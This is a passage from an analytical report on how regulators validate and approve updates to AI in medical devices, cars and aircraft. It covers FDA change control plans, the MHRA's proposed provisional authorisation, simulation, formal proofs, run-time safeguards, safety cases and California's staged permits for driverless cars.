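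Congress created an exception in December 2022. A maker can now submit a change plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can release the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition in August 2025. It is unclear how many of the authorised devices have a plan, although the FDA wants makers to describe each plan in the device's public summary. Other countries may follow. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt such plans.

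A plan starts with a "description of modifications", in which the maker lists each intended change. The FDA recommends that the list contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The next part, the "modification protocol", covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and includes the pass marks a new version must reach. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The plan ends with an "impact assessment", in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

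The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and has to be satisfied with every change in it. If problems with the plan remain, the agency can still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

When a new version is ready, the maker checks that the plan lists the change and that its staff followed the protocol. If so, it records the change and the test results in its own files, updates the labelling where necessary and releases the version. The maker can't release a version under the plan if it misses a pass mark. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", so the maker could not legally sell it, and the FDA could seek a seizure or a court order.

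The table applies the FDA's categories to a hypothetical program that looks for strokes on brain scans of adults.

| Change | Can a change plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more scans of the same type and from the same population | Yes |
| Accepting scans from another make of scanner | Yes |
| Using the patient's age as an extra input | Yes, if the change is limited |
| Adding a claim about a subgroup of the approved patients, after retraining on more of their scans | Sometimes |
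| Reading children's scans as well | Rarely, because it changes the approved patient group |
| Looking for tumours as well as strokes | No, because it changes the intended use |
| Lowering the plan's own pass marks | No, this generally needs a new submission |

The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current edition of the guidance keeps the basic arrangement, under which covered changes need no new marketing application but some other changes still do.

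In the test *E* + *R* < *C*, a change plan cuts the review time *R* to almost nothing for the updates it covers, but it does not shorten *E*, the time needed to gather evidence. Change plans therefore suit diagnostic software, for which *E* is often short. By the rule of three, if the program finds the stroke on 300 stroke scans in a row, the maker can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 such strokes. A computer can process 300 stored scans quickly, although collecting new ones with reliable diagnoses takes longer.

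Many countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, regulate software updates to cars differently. Under United Nations Regulation No. 156, an approval authority audits a manufacturer's process for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. The manufacturer then decides whether each update affects anything that regulators approved, and must return to the authority if it does. The FDA approves particular changes and their pass marks, whereas the UN rule relies more on the manufacturer to classify its own updates correctly. The rule also requires that a car can restore its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails to install, but this does not help if an update installs correctly and makes the car drive worse.

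Generative AI will be harder to fit into a change plan, because a maker cannot easily define pass marks for software that writes free text. If the software relies on another company's language model, the maker may not control when the model changes. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risk of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its discussion paper considers both how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools.

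### Whether the medical gate catches faults

Change plans take the original authorisation as their starting point, so they can be no better than the evidence behind that authorisation. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them, and 12 had posted results. Only three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

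These figures do not show that the other devices are unsafe, and Lunde's search may have missed unregistered trials. A good test on stored images shows whether diagnostic software finds strokes, but not whether doctors act on the alerts or whether patients do better as a result. If the original test missed a fault, for example because it included few patients with a certain condition, every later version can keep that fault and still meet the same pass marks.

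Recalls are another possible measure, since each one involves a problem that got past the gate, but they depend on someone noticing the problem. If a program misses 4 percent of tumours instead of 2 percent, no single case reveals the difference, because even a good program misses some. A device may therefore have few recalls because it is very safe or because its users aren't checking.

### Britain's proposed L-plates

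Britain is considering a gate that relies more on evidence from use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on AI in healthcare, and its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out a year later. It recommends provisional authorisation for new AI models, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe enough for fuller authorisation. Monitoring would continue as long as the device was in use, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers. The government has promised a formal response.

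According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a British news article that quotes the commission's report at length, the commission expects it to become "more difficult and impractical" to identify and check changes to an AI product before it goes on sale. It therefore wants the MHRA to have clear ways of authorising changes in advance, as the FDA does. Provisional models would go to hospitals that could show they were ready to supervise them. The commission also found that many AI products are in the lowest risk class because their makers put them there, and that some may need more oversight than self-registration.

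Provisional use could produce worthwhile evidence fairly quickly. If hospitals used a model on 20,000 patients without a serious failure, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence, using the rule of three, that its rate of serious failure is below about 1 in 6,700. That bound would be useful for many diagnostic tasks, though it falls far short of aviation standards.

But the figure would describe the model and its supervisors together. If doctors corrected most of the model's errors during the provisional period, the record would provide little evidence of how safe the model would be with less supervision. Hospitals would have to log the errors doctors caught as well as those that reached patients.

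If a model changes halfway through its provisional period, only half of the record comes from its current version. How much the other half counts depends on the same judgement about φ. The MHRA could require makers to freeze a model during the trial, or to restart the trial after major changes, but either requirement would slow the process that the L-plates are supposed to speed up.

According to MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026), the commissioners had already asked in March 2026 what performance data regulators can see under change plans, and had agreed to consider how to build in monitoring after release. In the United States, makers keep most of this information in their own files. The FDA gets a summary of past changes with a maker's next submission, which could be years later.

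More monitoring also means more work for hospitals. Jennifer Dixon is a member of the commission and chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for it. She told the MHRA that "the real test" would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity and skills to do this monitoring.

### Small steps and frozen faults

A series of updates can add up to a large change even if each one looks harmless. Suppose a plan let each version of the stroke program have a detection rate up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, to allow for chance variation in the tests. Ten updates could take the rate from 95 percent to 85 percent, and every one would pass. A fixed pass mark of 94 percent would prevent this, so a good plan compares each new version with a fixed standard and not with the previous version.

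American law applies a similar safeguard to devices on the 510(k) route. If a predicate has a change plan, the maker of a new device must compare the new device with the version of the predicate that the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan. This stops gradual decline in one product from lowering the standard for its competitors. The protection is incomplete because a modified device can itself become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The FDA then looks at the device's current performance but does not intend to re-examine whether earlier changes made under the plan were adequate.

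Even with a fixed pass mark, a harmful version can pass its test by chance. If each harmful version has a 5 percent chance of passing and a maker tests twelve of them in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. Reusing the same scans increases the risk, because developers gradually learn which changes do well on them. Averages can also hide a decline in one group of patients, which is why the FDA wants the tests to cover the whole population the device serves.

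Zhao and colleagues' theorem illustrates how doubt accumulates over a series of updates, even when the evidence for each one is good. Suppose a car company releases an update every month and an assessor is 99 percent sure that each is no worse than the last. After twelve updates, the assessor can guarantee only 88 percent confidence that the latest version is no worse than the original. If the original drove 69 million miles without a death and nobody has learned anything from the versions in between, the latest one needs about 131 million further miles, compared with 19 million after a single update.

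One argument against reviewing every update is that it would keep known faults in use for longer. Suppose a program reads 100,000 scans that show strokes each year and misses 5 percent of them, and a retrained version would miss 4 percent. During a three-month review, the old program would miss about 250 more strokes than the new one would have. In the passages that HTN quotes, the British commission similarly argues that AI models need "timely updating" to stay safe and that the current rules make this difficult. Even software that never changes can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

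Which consideration should win depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad update. Let *q* be the chance that an update is harmful, *x* the harm that a bad update does each month, *y* the benefit that a good one brings each month, and *D* the number of months before anyone detects a bad one. Even if reviewers caught every bad update, reviewing them all would prevent more harm than it caused only if

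*q* × *x* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *y* × *R*

Suppose one update in ten is harmful and a review takes three months. If bad updates do as much harm as good ones do good, reviewing every update is worthwhile only when a bad one would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 27 months. If bad updates do five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about five and a half months.

This favours change plans for software whose errors come to light within weeks, provided someone is monitoring it and can restore the old version. It favours outside review where errors may stay hidden, as in cancer screening, where a missed tumour can take years to appear. Driving software has both kinds of error. A fleet operator would quickly notice an update that made its cars stop for no reason, but a modest rise in the death rate could go undetected for hundreds of millions of miles. Even if California required a change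 plan for such updates, the manufacturer would need a test that could predict deaths on the road.

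## Simulation, proof and run-time safeguards as substitutes for testing

Simulation is the usual candidate for such a test, because a computer can run thousands of virtual cars at once without endangering anyone. Engineers can also prove mathematically that part of a system behaves correctly, or let a simple, thoroughly checked component overrule the complex one. All of these methods replace road miles with assumptions that need evidence of their own.

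### Simulated scenarios

A simulator combines the driving software with a virtual world and a model of how other road users behave. To create the scenarios it needs, engineers start with a verbal description, such as a van cutting in ahead of the car, then give each quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres, and finally pick exact values for one run. Hodge and colleagues call these stages functional, logical and concrete scenarios. The simulator records what the car did in each run, including measurements such as its smallest distance from an obstacle.

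Random values cover ordinary driving well but rarely produce the combinations that cause trouble. Hodge and colleagues built a system to find those combinations using language models small enough to run on a laptop. One model writes a scenario from the machine's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and a second model reviews the draft. The system runs the revised scenario in a simulator and uses the measurements to determine whether to write similar scenarios or try something new. In simulation, the system exposed hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods.

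A list of failures helps engineers fix them, but it does not give a failure rate. If a search finds 40 ways to crash, the car may be dangerous, or the 40 situations may be so strange that no real car will ever encounter them. To estimate a death rate, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads.

### Importance sampling

If engineers know those frequencies, they can use importance sampling, which means simulating rare events far more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. A scenario with probability *p* on the road and *q* in the simulator is weighted by *p*/*q* in the final average.

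Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and that the car crashes in 1 percent of those cases and never otherwise. The car's crash rate is then one in 10 million trips. Estimating this rate to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100 crashes, or a billion simulated trips. If engineers put a dangerous cut-in into half of the trips, one trip in 200 ends in a crash, and 20,000 trips are enough instead of a billion. Each crash then counts for only 1/50,000, because cut-ins are 50,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality. The estimated crash rate is 100/50,000 divided by 20,000, or one in 10 million.

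The best-known demonstration for cars is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers around a car to choose when to make a dangerous move. To make training practical, they removed uneventful moments from the data, so the algorithm trained mainly on situations that could lead to a crash. They then drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles and reported that the evaluation went 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A speed-up of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

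However, importance sampling saves work only on the failures that engineers chose to oversample. Suppose the car in the example also crashes on one ordinary trip in 10 million because it mistakes a shadow for a wall. This doubles the true crash rate. But the 20,000 simulated trips include only 10,000 ordinary ones, so the second fault has about a one in 1,000 chance of appearing. The engineers would almost always report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

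The simulator can also be wrong about the world. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. They imagine a simulator that predicts the crash rate of one driving program almost perfectly. Engineers then change the program, and very occasionally the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers. Because the old version never did this, the simulator's accuracy on the old version is no evidence that it can predict how real drivers would react to the new one.

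A simulator that is accurate for one version may not be accurate for the next, but simulators are still useful. Many failures, such as braking too late, depend mostly on physics that engineers can check separately. A company can also run every update overnight through all the scenarios that have ever caused trouble, which shortens *E*, the time needed to gather evidence, for known kinds of failure. Simulation provides much weaker evidence about unknown kinds, because engineers have to think of a situation, such as a badly marked construction closure, before they can simulate it.

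### Proofs about neural networks

A proof covers every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Engineers give a proof tool a mathematical description of the system and a property the system should have. The tool confirms that the property holds across the range, finds a case where it fails, or runs out of time.

For a camera system, even stating the property to be proved is hard. The National Academies' committee points out that nobody knows how to specify, in terms a proof tool could use, that an image contains a car. Tools can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to the pixels will not change the network's output, but the committee says these methods do not scale to large networks.

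Collision avoidance between aircraft is a more promising case, because the inputs are a few numbers such as distance, direction and speed. ACAS X is a new family of systems that warn pilots to climb, descend or turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed a table that scores every possible instruction in every situation. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs about 4 gigabytes. Current flight computers have around half a gigabyte. A neural network can store a close copy of the table in far less space, but it sometimes gives the wrong instruction, which could steer one aircraft towards the other.

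Researchers first tried to prove selected properties of such networks. A tool called Reluplex proved ten such properties for early versions, but the computing time grew exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied a more direct method, called a safety net, to two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. After training, a computer compares the network with every point in the table and stores the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system searches these stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing.

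| | Turning instructions | Climb and descent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total memory | 5 MB | 234 MB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 millionths of a second | 46 millionths of a second |

Both programs would fit into a current flight computer, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second. The combined system matches the table at every checked point however poor the network is, because a worse network just needs more corrections. If engineers retrain the network, a computer can repeat the entire check, so nobody has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. Training the larger system took eleven days, whereas a retrained car might need years of driving.

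The guarantee is only that the system agrees with the table. Whether the table gives good advice depends on how well its designers modelled the behaviour of aircraft. The guarantee also rests on the assumption that the sensor readings are correct. Christensen and colleagues assume that every other aircraft broadcasts its position, and that the pilot checks whether an instruction is safe to follow.

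The proof also covers only the points in the table. Directions have 41 possible values, about one every 9 degrees, and the system rounds a real bearing to the nearest one. Nobody has proved that the rounded answer is right for an aircraft between two points. An earlier safety net covered the regions between points, but only for one pair of speeds and one time to closest approach. The new program for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at about 120 knots. The real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that with that range, each network would face about 1.2 billion situations instead of 54,000.

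That may still be feasible, but the method cannot work for cameras. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to check one by one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Developers can also prove properties of the rules a car follows, instead of the network that sees the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash, but it can still be in one, because a car hemmed in by traffic cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

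The simplest rule sets the distance to the car in front. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, may still be accelerating at a rate *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with ρ at half a second, *a* at 2 metres per second squared, *b* at 4 and *B* at 8. The safe distance is then 79 metres. If the rear car starts at least this far back and brakes as required whenever the gap shrinks to *d*, it cannot hit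 the front car, however abruptly that car slows down within its limit.

The proof's safety guarantee depends on the numbers put into it. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to 119 metres, and a car that keeps 79 metres can crash while obeying its rule. More cautious numbers would cover this case, but the car would leave such large gaps that it held up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid overly defensive driving and say that the industry should settle the values with regulators. Choosing the braking rates therefore means deciding how much risk to tolerate.

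The rule also assumes that the car knows where the other vehicles are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues return to statistics to validate this sensing. They aim for one death per billion hours of driving and say about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to support that target, because the car would use independent sensing systems that rarely fail together.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If each of two systems misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate for each system takes 90,000 hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, such as heavy snow, they will fail together once in 3 million hours, about 300 times too often. Cameras and radar probably have less in common than two programs written to the same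 specification, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a good reason to measure joint failures instead of assuming independence.

### Simple safeguards for complex controllers

A run-time safeguard is a simpler, separately checked component that monitors a complex one in operation and overrides it when it leaves safe limits. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within limits engineers already understand.

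The general form of this design is called Simplex. Engineers define a set of safe states and a subset of them from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, runs the system while it stays inside that subset. The simple controller takes over when the system reaches the subset's boundary.

In a Simplex design, engineers have to prove that the simple controller and the switch are correct, but not the complex controller. This saves a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, for which a full proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of driving software would take at least 2,500 person-years. AI tools that write proofs may greatly reduce this work, but engineers would still have to state what a vision system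 is supposed to do.

A safeguard can also make statistical testing practical. Suppose driving software makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and the safeguard misses one such error in 10,000. Together they fail once in a billion hours. Testing the whole system to that level would take 3 billion hours. If the software and safeguard are tested separately, the software needs 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, which 100 cars running day and night could complete in about four months. The safeguard needs 30,000 successful interventions, which engineers can stage on a track or in a simulator.

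The calculation is valid only if the safeguard handles the software's real errors as well as it handled the staged ones. If fog confuses both the software and the safeguard, the safeguard may fail when the car needs it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also asks in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't used all the time. The usual answer is that the backup does the job less well. A backup that stops the car whenever something is in front of it may be safe, but the car would work poorly as a taxi. Stopping is not always safe either, for instance in the fast lane of a freeway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

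### When the safeguard has to see

An aircraft's safeguard can often work from simple measurements such as speed and altitude. In a car, perception is the most complicated and error-prone part of the system. If the safeguard relies on the car's main vision system, it will repeat that system's mistakes. A separate vision system for the safeguard may be just as hard to verify as the main one.

Jackson and colleagues want a safeguard to be simple enough to verify, to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and to step in only when necessary. They argue that a conventional design cannot meet all three requirements for a car. Their example is a car driving through snow with a safeguard that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. If the safeguard brakes when 10 percent of the pulses come back from something close, it will stop for snowflakes on an empty road, but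 if it waits for 90 percent, it will miss a motorcycle. It could use an algorithm to tell snow from solid objects, but engineers would then have to verify that algorithm.

Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple and rarely brakes without cause, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. A safeguard based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can act earlier, but it needs the car's full perception system to locate other road users.

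Jackson and colleagues propose that the main system do the difficult work and give the safeguard evidence that is easy to check. Before driving on, the main system selects lidar readings that show a clear path and sends them to the safeguard in a "certificate". The safeguard checks that the readings came from the sensor and that they cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. If the main system can't produce such readings, the safeguard blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one. Checking a certificate takes far less code than producing one.

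The team tried the idea on a race car and formally verified the lidar check. The approach handles snow well, but it still depends on the sensors working properly. An empty road can also be dangerous, because lidar readings can't prove that a child behind a parked van will stay there. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests that language models could help safeguards anticipate events, such as a car braking for a pedestrian near a crossing. Ferrando wants the safeguard to discard any prediction it cannot verify, which keeps it simple but loses much of the foresight.

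A car must also recognise when it has left its operating domain. The National Academies' committee notes that a detector for fog or rain may itself rely on machine learning and make errors. A safeguard that switches on only when the detector reports fog or rain is no more reliable than the detector.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation authorities have decades of experience with redundancy and backup systems, yet they have been slow to accept machine learning where a failure could kill. Engineers give each piece of aircraft software a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, are writing a joint standard for machine learning. In a presentation of the draft, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) limited the first issue to level C and below.

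| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Within the first issue of the joint standard? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No |
| B | Hazardous | No |
| C | Major | Yes |
| D | Minor | Yes |
| E | No safety effect | No assurance needed |

The ordinary standards rely on tracing. Engineers break each requirement for the aircraft into requirements for its systems, then a software design and finally code, and reviewers follow the links in both directions. The FAA's roadmap explains that learning breaks these links, because nobody can say which of a network's thousands of weights carries out which requirement. Engineers also struggle to list the ways the network might fail, which is a normal step in analysing any aircraft system.

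Standard software tests are also much less useful for neural networks. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. But a typical neural network runs as a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single input can execute every statement, whether the weights are good or bad.

At the middle levels, the required reliability is still low enough for developers to test. The usual target for a major failure is about one in 100,000 flight hours, which takes 300,000 hours to demonstrate, compared with 3 billion for a catastrophic failure. Christensen and colleagues cite projects that fitted machine learning into the ordinary process up to level C, including a program that recognises runway signs, but say the standard methods are insufficient above that level. They argue that a safety net would meet the European regulator's main verification objectives because it checks every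 point instead of a sample, but they have shown this only for their simplified programs.

The FAA is starting with less critical uses and agreeing on the evidence with each applicant. It hopes to turn this experience into general guidance later. The FAA estimated in its July 2024 roadmap that methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. The estimate covers "learned" systems, which do not change once in service. The FAA gives lower priority to "learning" systems, which keep adapting in flight, and expects them to remain a research topic for longer.

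Even a learned system needs new safety assurance for every version, and the FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a developer can update it. *E* and *R* therefore determine how fast the technology changes in aviation, and the validation gate keeps up by slowing that change.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a general framework that sorts AI into four levels, from tools that only process information, through assistance and cooperation with people, to "advanced automation" with little or no human intervention in real time (EASA, 2026). Advanced automation includes operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). EASA published guidance for assistance and cooperation in 2024 and proposed guidance for advanced automation in June 2026. The new draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

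Binding rules are further behind. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that by September the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

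The joint standard has also been delayed. The working group published a statement of concerns about AI in 2020, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. EUROCAE had planned to publish the standard by the end of that year, but its current *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. A study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is scheduled for June 2027.

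So the industry will have taken at least six years to get from a list of concerns to a standard that excludes the most critical functions and all systems that keep learning. The delay is less harmful than it looks, because developers can agree on evidence with the FAA project by project, and conventional software already does most of these jobs very safely. The delay matters more for functions that conventional software cannot perform, such as finding a place to land from camera images when no pilot is on board. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 final report on three years of research, examined run-time safeguards among other methods and still concluded that aviation needs new standards and certification processes.

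### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Since no single method is enough, developers combine several in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Part of a safety case for a hypothetical freeway taxi might look like this.

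| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The car keeps a safe distance from vehicles it has detected | Proof of the driving rule | Brakes weaker than the proof assumes |
| The car detects the vehicles ahead | Recorded drives with two kinds of sensor | Weather that affects both sensors |
| The safeguard corrects dangerous plans | Verified code and staged tests | A danger that the safeguard cannot detect |
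| No other common situation leads to a crash | Simulation and driving records | A situation that nobody simulated |

Other industries have long relied on such reasoning. Jackson and colleagues point out that people trust a skyscraper because engineers have analysed the forces on it, not because anyone has tested it by trying to knock it down. But engineers know the properties of steel far better than anyone knows those of a large neural network.

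Doubts about the separate claims also add up. An assessor who is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims in the table can guarantee only 80 percent confidence that all of them are true. For very strict targets, the expected failure rate can depend mostly on the chance of a mistake in the argument. Suppose a safety case supports a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed and the true rate is one in 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then about one in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target.

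Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this conclusion and may overlook signs of danger. She proposed that engineers instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

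The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

Defenders reply that any approval process can suffer from this bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. The Nimrod review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer and renaming them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on methods for such arguments, want developers to record and answer each "defeater", a specific reason why a claim might be false. The last column of the table is a simple version of this.

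These replies are convincing about the format, but a developer who wants a permit still has an incentive to list weak objections that are easy to answer. The more effective remedy is an independent reviewer with the time and expertise to find strong objections. There is little measured evidence on how much either practice reduces accidents.

Updates make the reviewer's work harder. Lee and colleagues propose software that links each claim to current test results and monitoring data. This software could report within minutes that the car's sensors have begun to miss more vehicles. But it would not detect missing claims, so a reviewer would still have to look for them after each update.

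## Permission in stages: the record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis began carrying the public long before anyone could finish the tests and arguments that would ideally come first. Regulators allowed this in stages, with each approval permitting wider use or less supervision than the last. A small fleet on a few streets can do only limited harm, and its record helps the regulator decide whether to allow a larger one.

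### How limited use pays for wider use

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain kind of failure, such as a crash that injures someone. By the rule of three, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the fleet then drives another *m* miles at that worst plausible rate, it will have about 3*m*/*n* failures. A regulator that accepts at most *H* expected failures in the next stage can therefore allow

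*m* = *Hn*/3

Each stage can be larger than the last because the record behind it is longer. If *H* is 3, the fleet can double its total mileage at every stage, and it takes 13 stages to go from 50,000 miles to more than 275 million. If *H* is 0.3, the total can grow by only 10 percent per stage, and the same increase takes 91 stages.

The formula assumes that the next stage resembles the previous ones, so the old record is weaker evidence for a new city, a faster road or a retrained model. The formula also allows no driving when *n* is zero, so the first stage needs some other protection, usually a test driver who can take over.

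### California's three permits

California's rules apply the same idea without the formula. The table combines two California DMV documents, *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, on testing, and *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, on public use. It covers an ordinary car that will eventually operate without a driver.

| Permit | What the company needs first | What the company may do | Duration |
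|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trials in controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads, trained test drivers, a safety case and $5 million in insurance or similar cover | Drive on public roads under supervision, without charging passengers | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver, records of crashes and system failures, a monitored communication link and a plan for dealing with emergency crews | Drive with nobody at the wheel, still without charging passengers | Two years, renewable |
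| Deployment | 50,000 autonomous miles under the driverless testing permit and a safety case for public use | Offer the car to the public | No expiry date |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each step, up to 400,000 of which can be driven in other states. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules left the commission's requirements unchanged.

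Waymo moved through these stages slowly. According to the California DMV, the company has had authority to test with a driver since 2014 and received its driverless testing permit in October 2018. It received a deployment permit in 2021 and began offering passengers rides on Los Angeles freeways in November 2025, eleven years after it was first allowed to test with a driver.

The last permit, for deployment, is the least restrictive in two respects. It lasts until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up, whereas the DMV has to renew testing permits every two years. The company also needs new approval to change where, when or how fast its cars drive, but not to add more cars. A larger fleet increases the harm that a shared fault could do. Between February and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly half a million driverless miles a day, enough to cover the 50,000-mile testing minimum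 in under three hours.

The DMV controls this growth mainly through its power to restrict a permit later. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the driving system has an open federal recall. A company that asks for a hearing after an immediate order must get one within 21 days, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem.

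### Self-certification and type approval

Federal law has no comparable series of permits. Under self-certification, a carmaker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and can sell it without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards and order a recall. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need a federal exemption, but the standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags rather than how well the car drives. California's deployment rules therefore have companies certify that the driving system meets federal standards, "if any".

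European countries use type approval, in which an authority has to approve a representative vehicle before the maker can sell that type. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles initially limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year, which capped the number of cars that could share a fault. The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system, first allowed the system to operate at up to 60 kilometres per hour and later at up to 130.

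In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general and planned a final vote for June. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in use. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. It scheduled pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and the full authorisation system for the second half of 2027. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

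Type approval lets an authority stop a dangerous design before it reaches the road, while self-certification lets a good design get there sooner. Both systems lack evidence about rare crashes. A European authority examining a new car has the same problem as the DMV, because the evidence that would settle whether the car is safe comes from its use on the road.

### Two studies of Waymo's crashes

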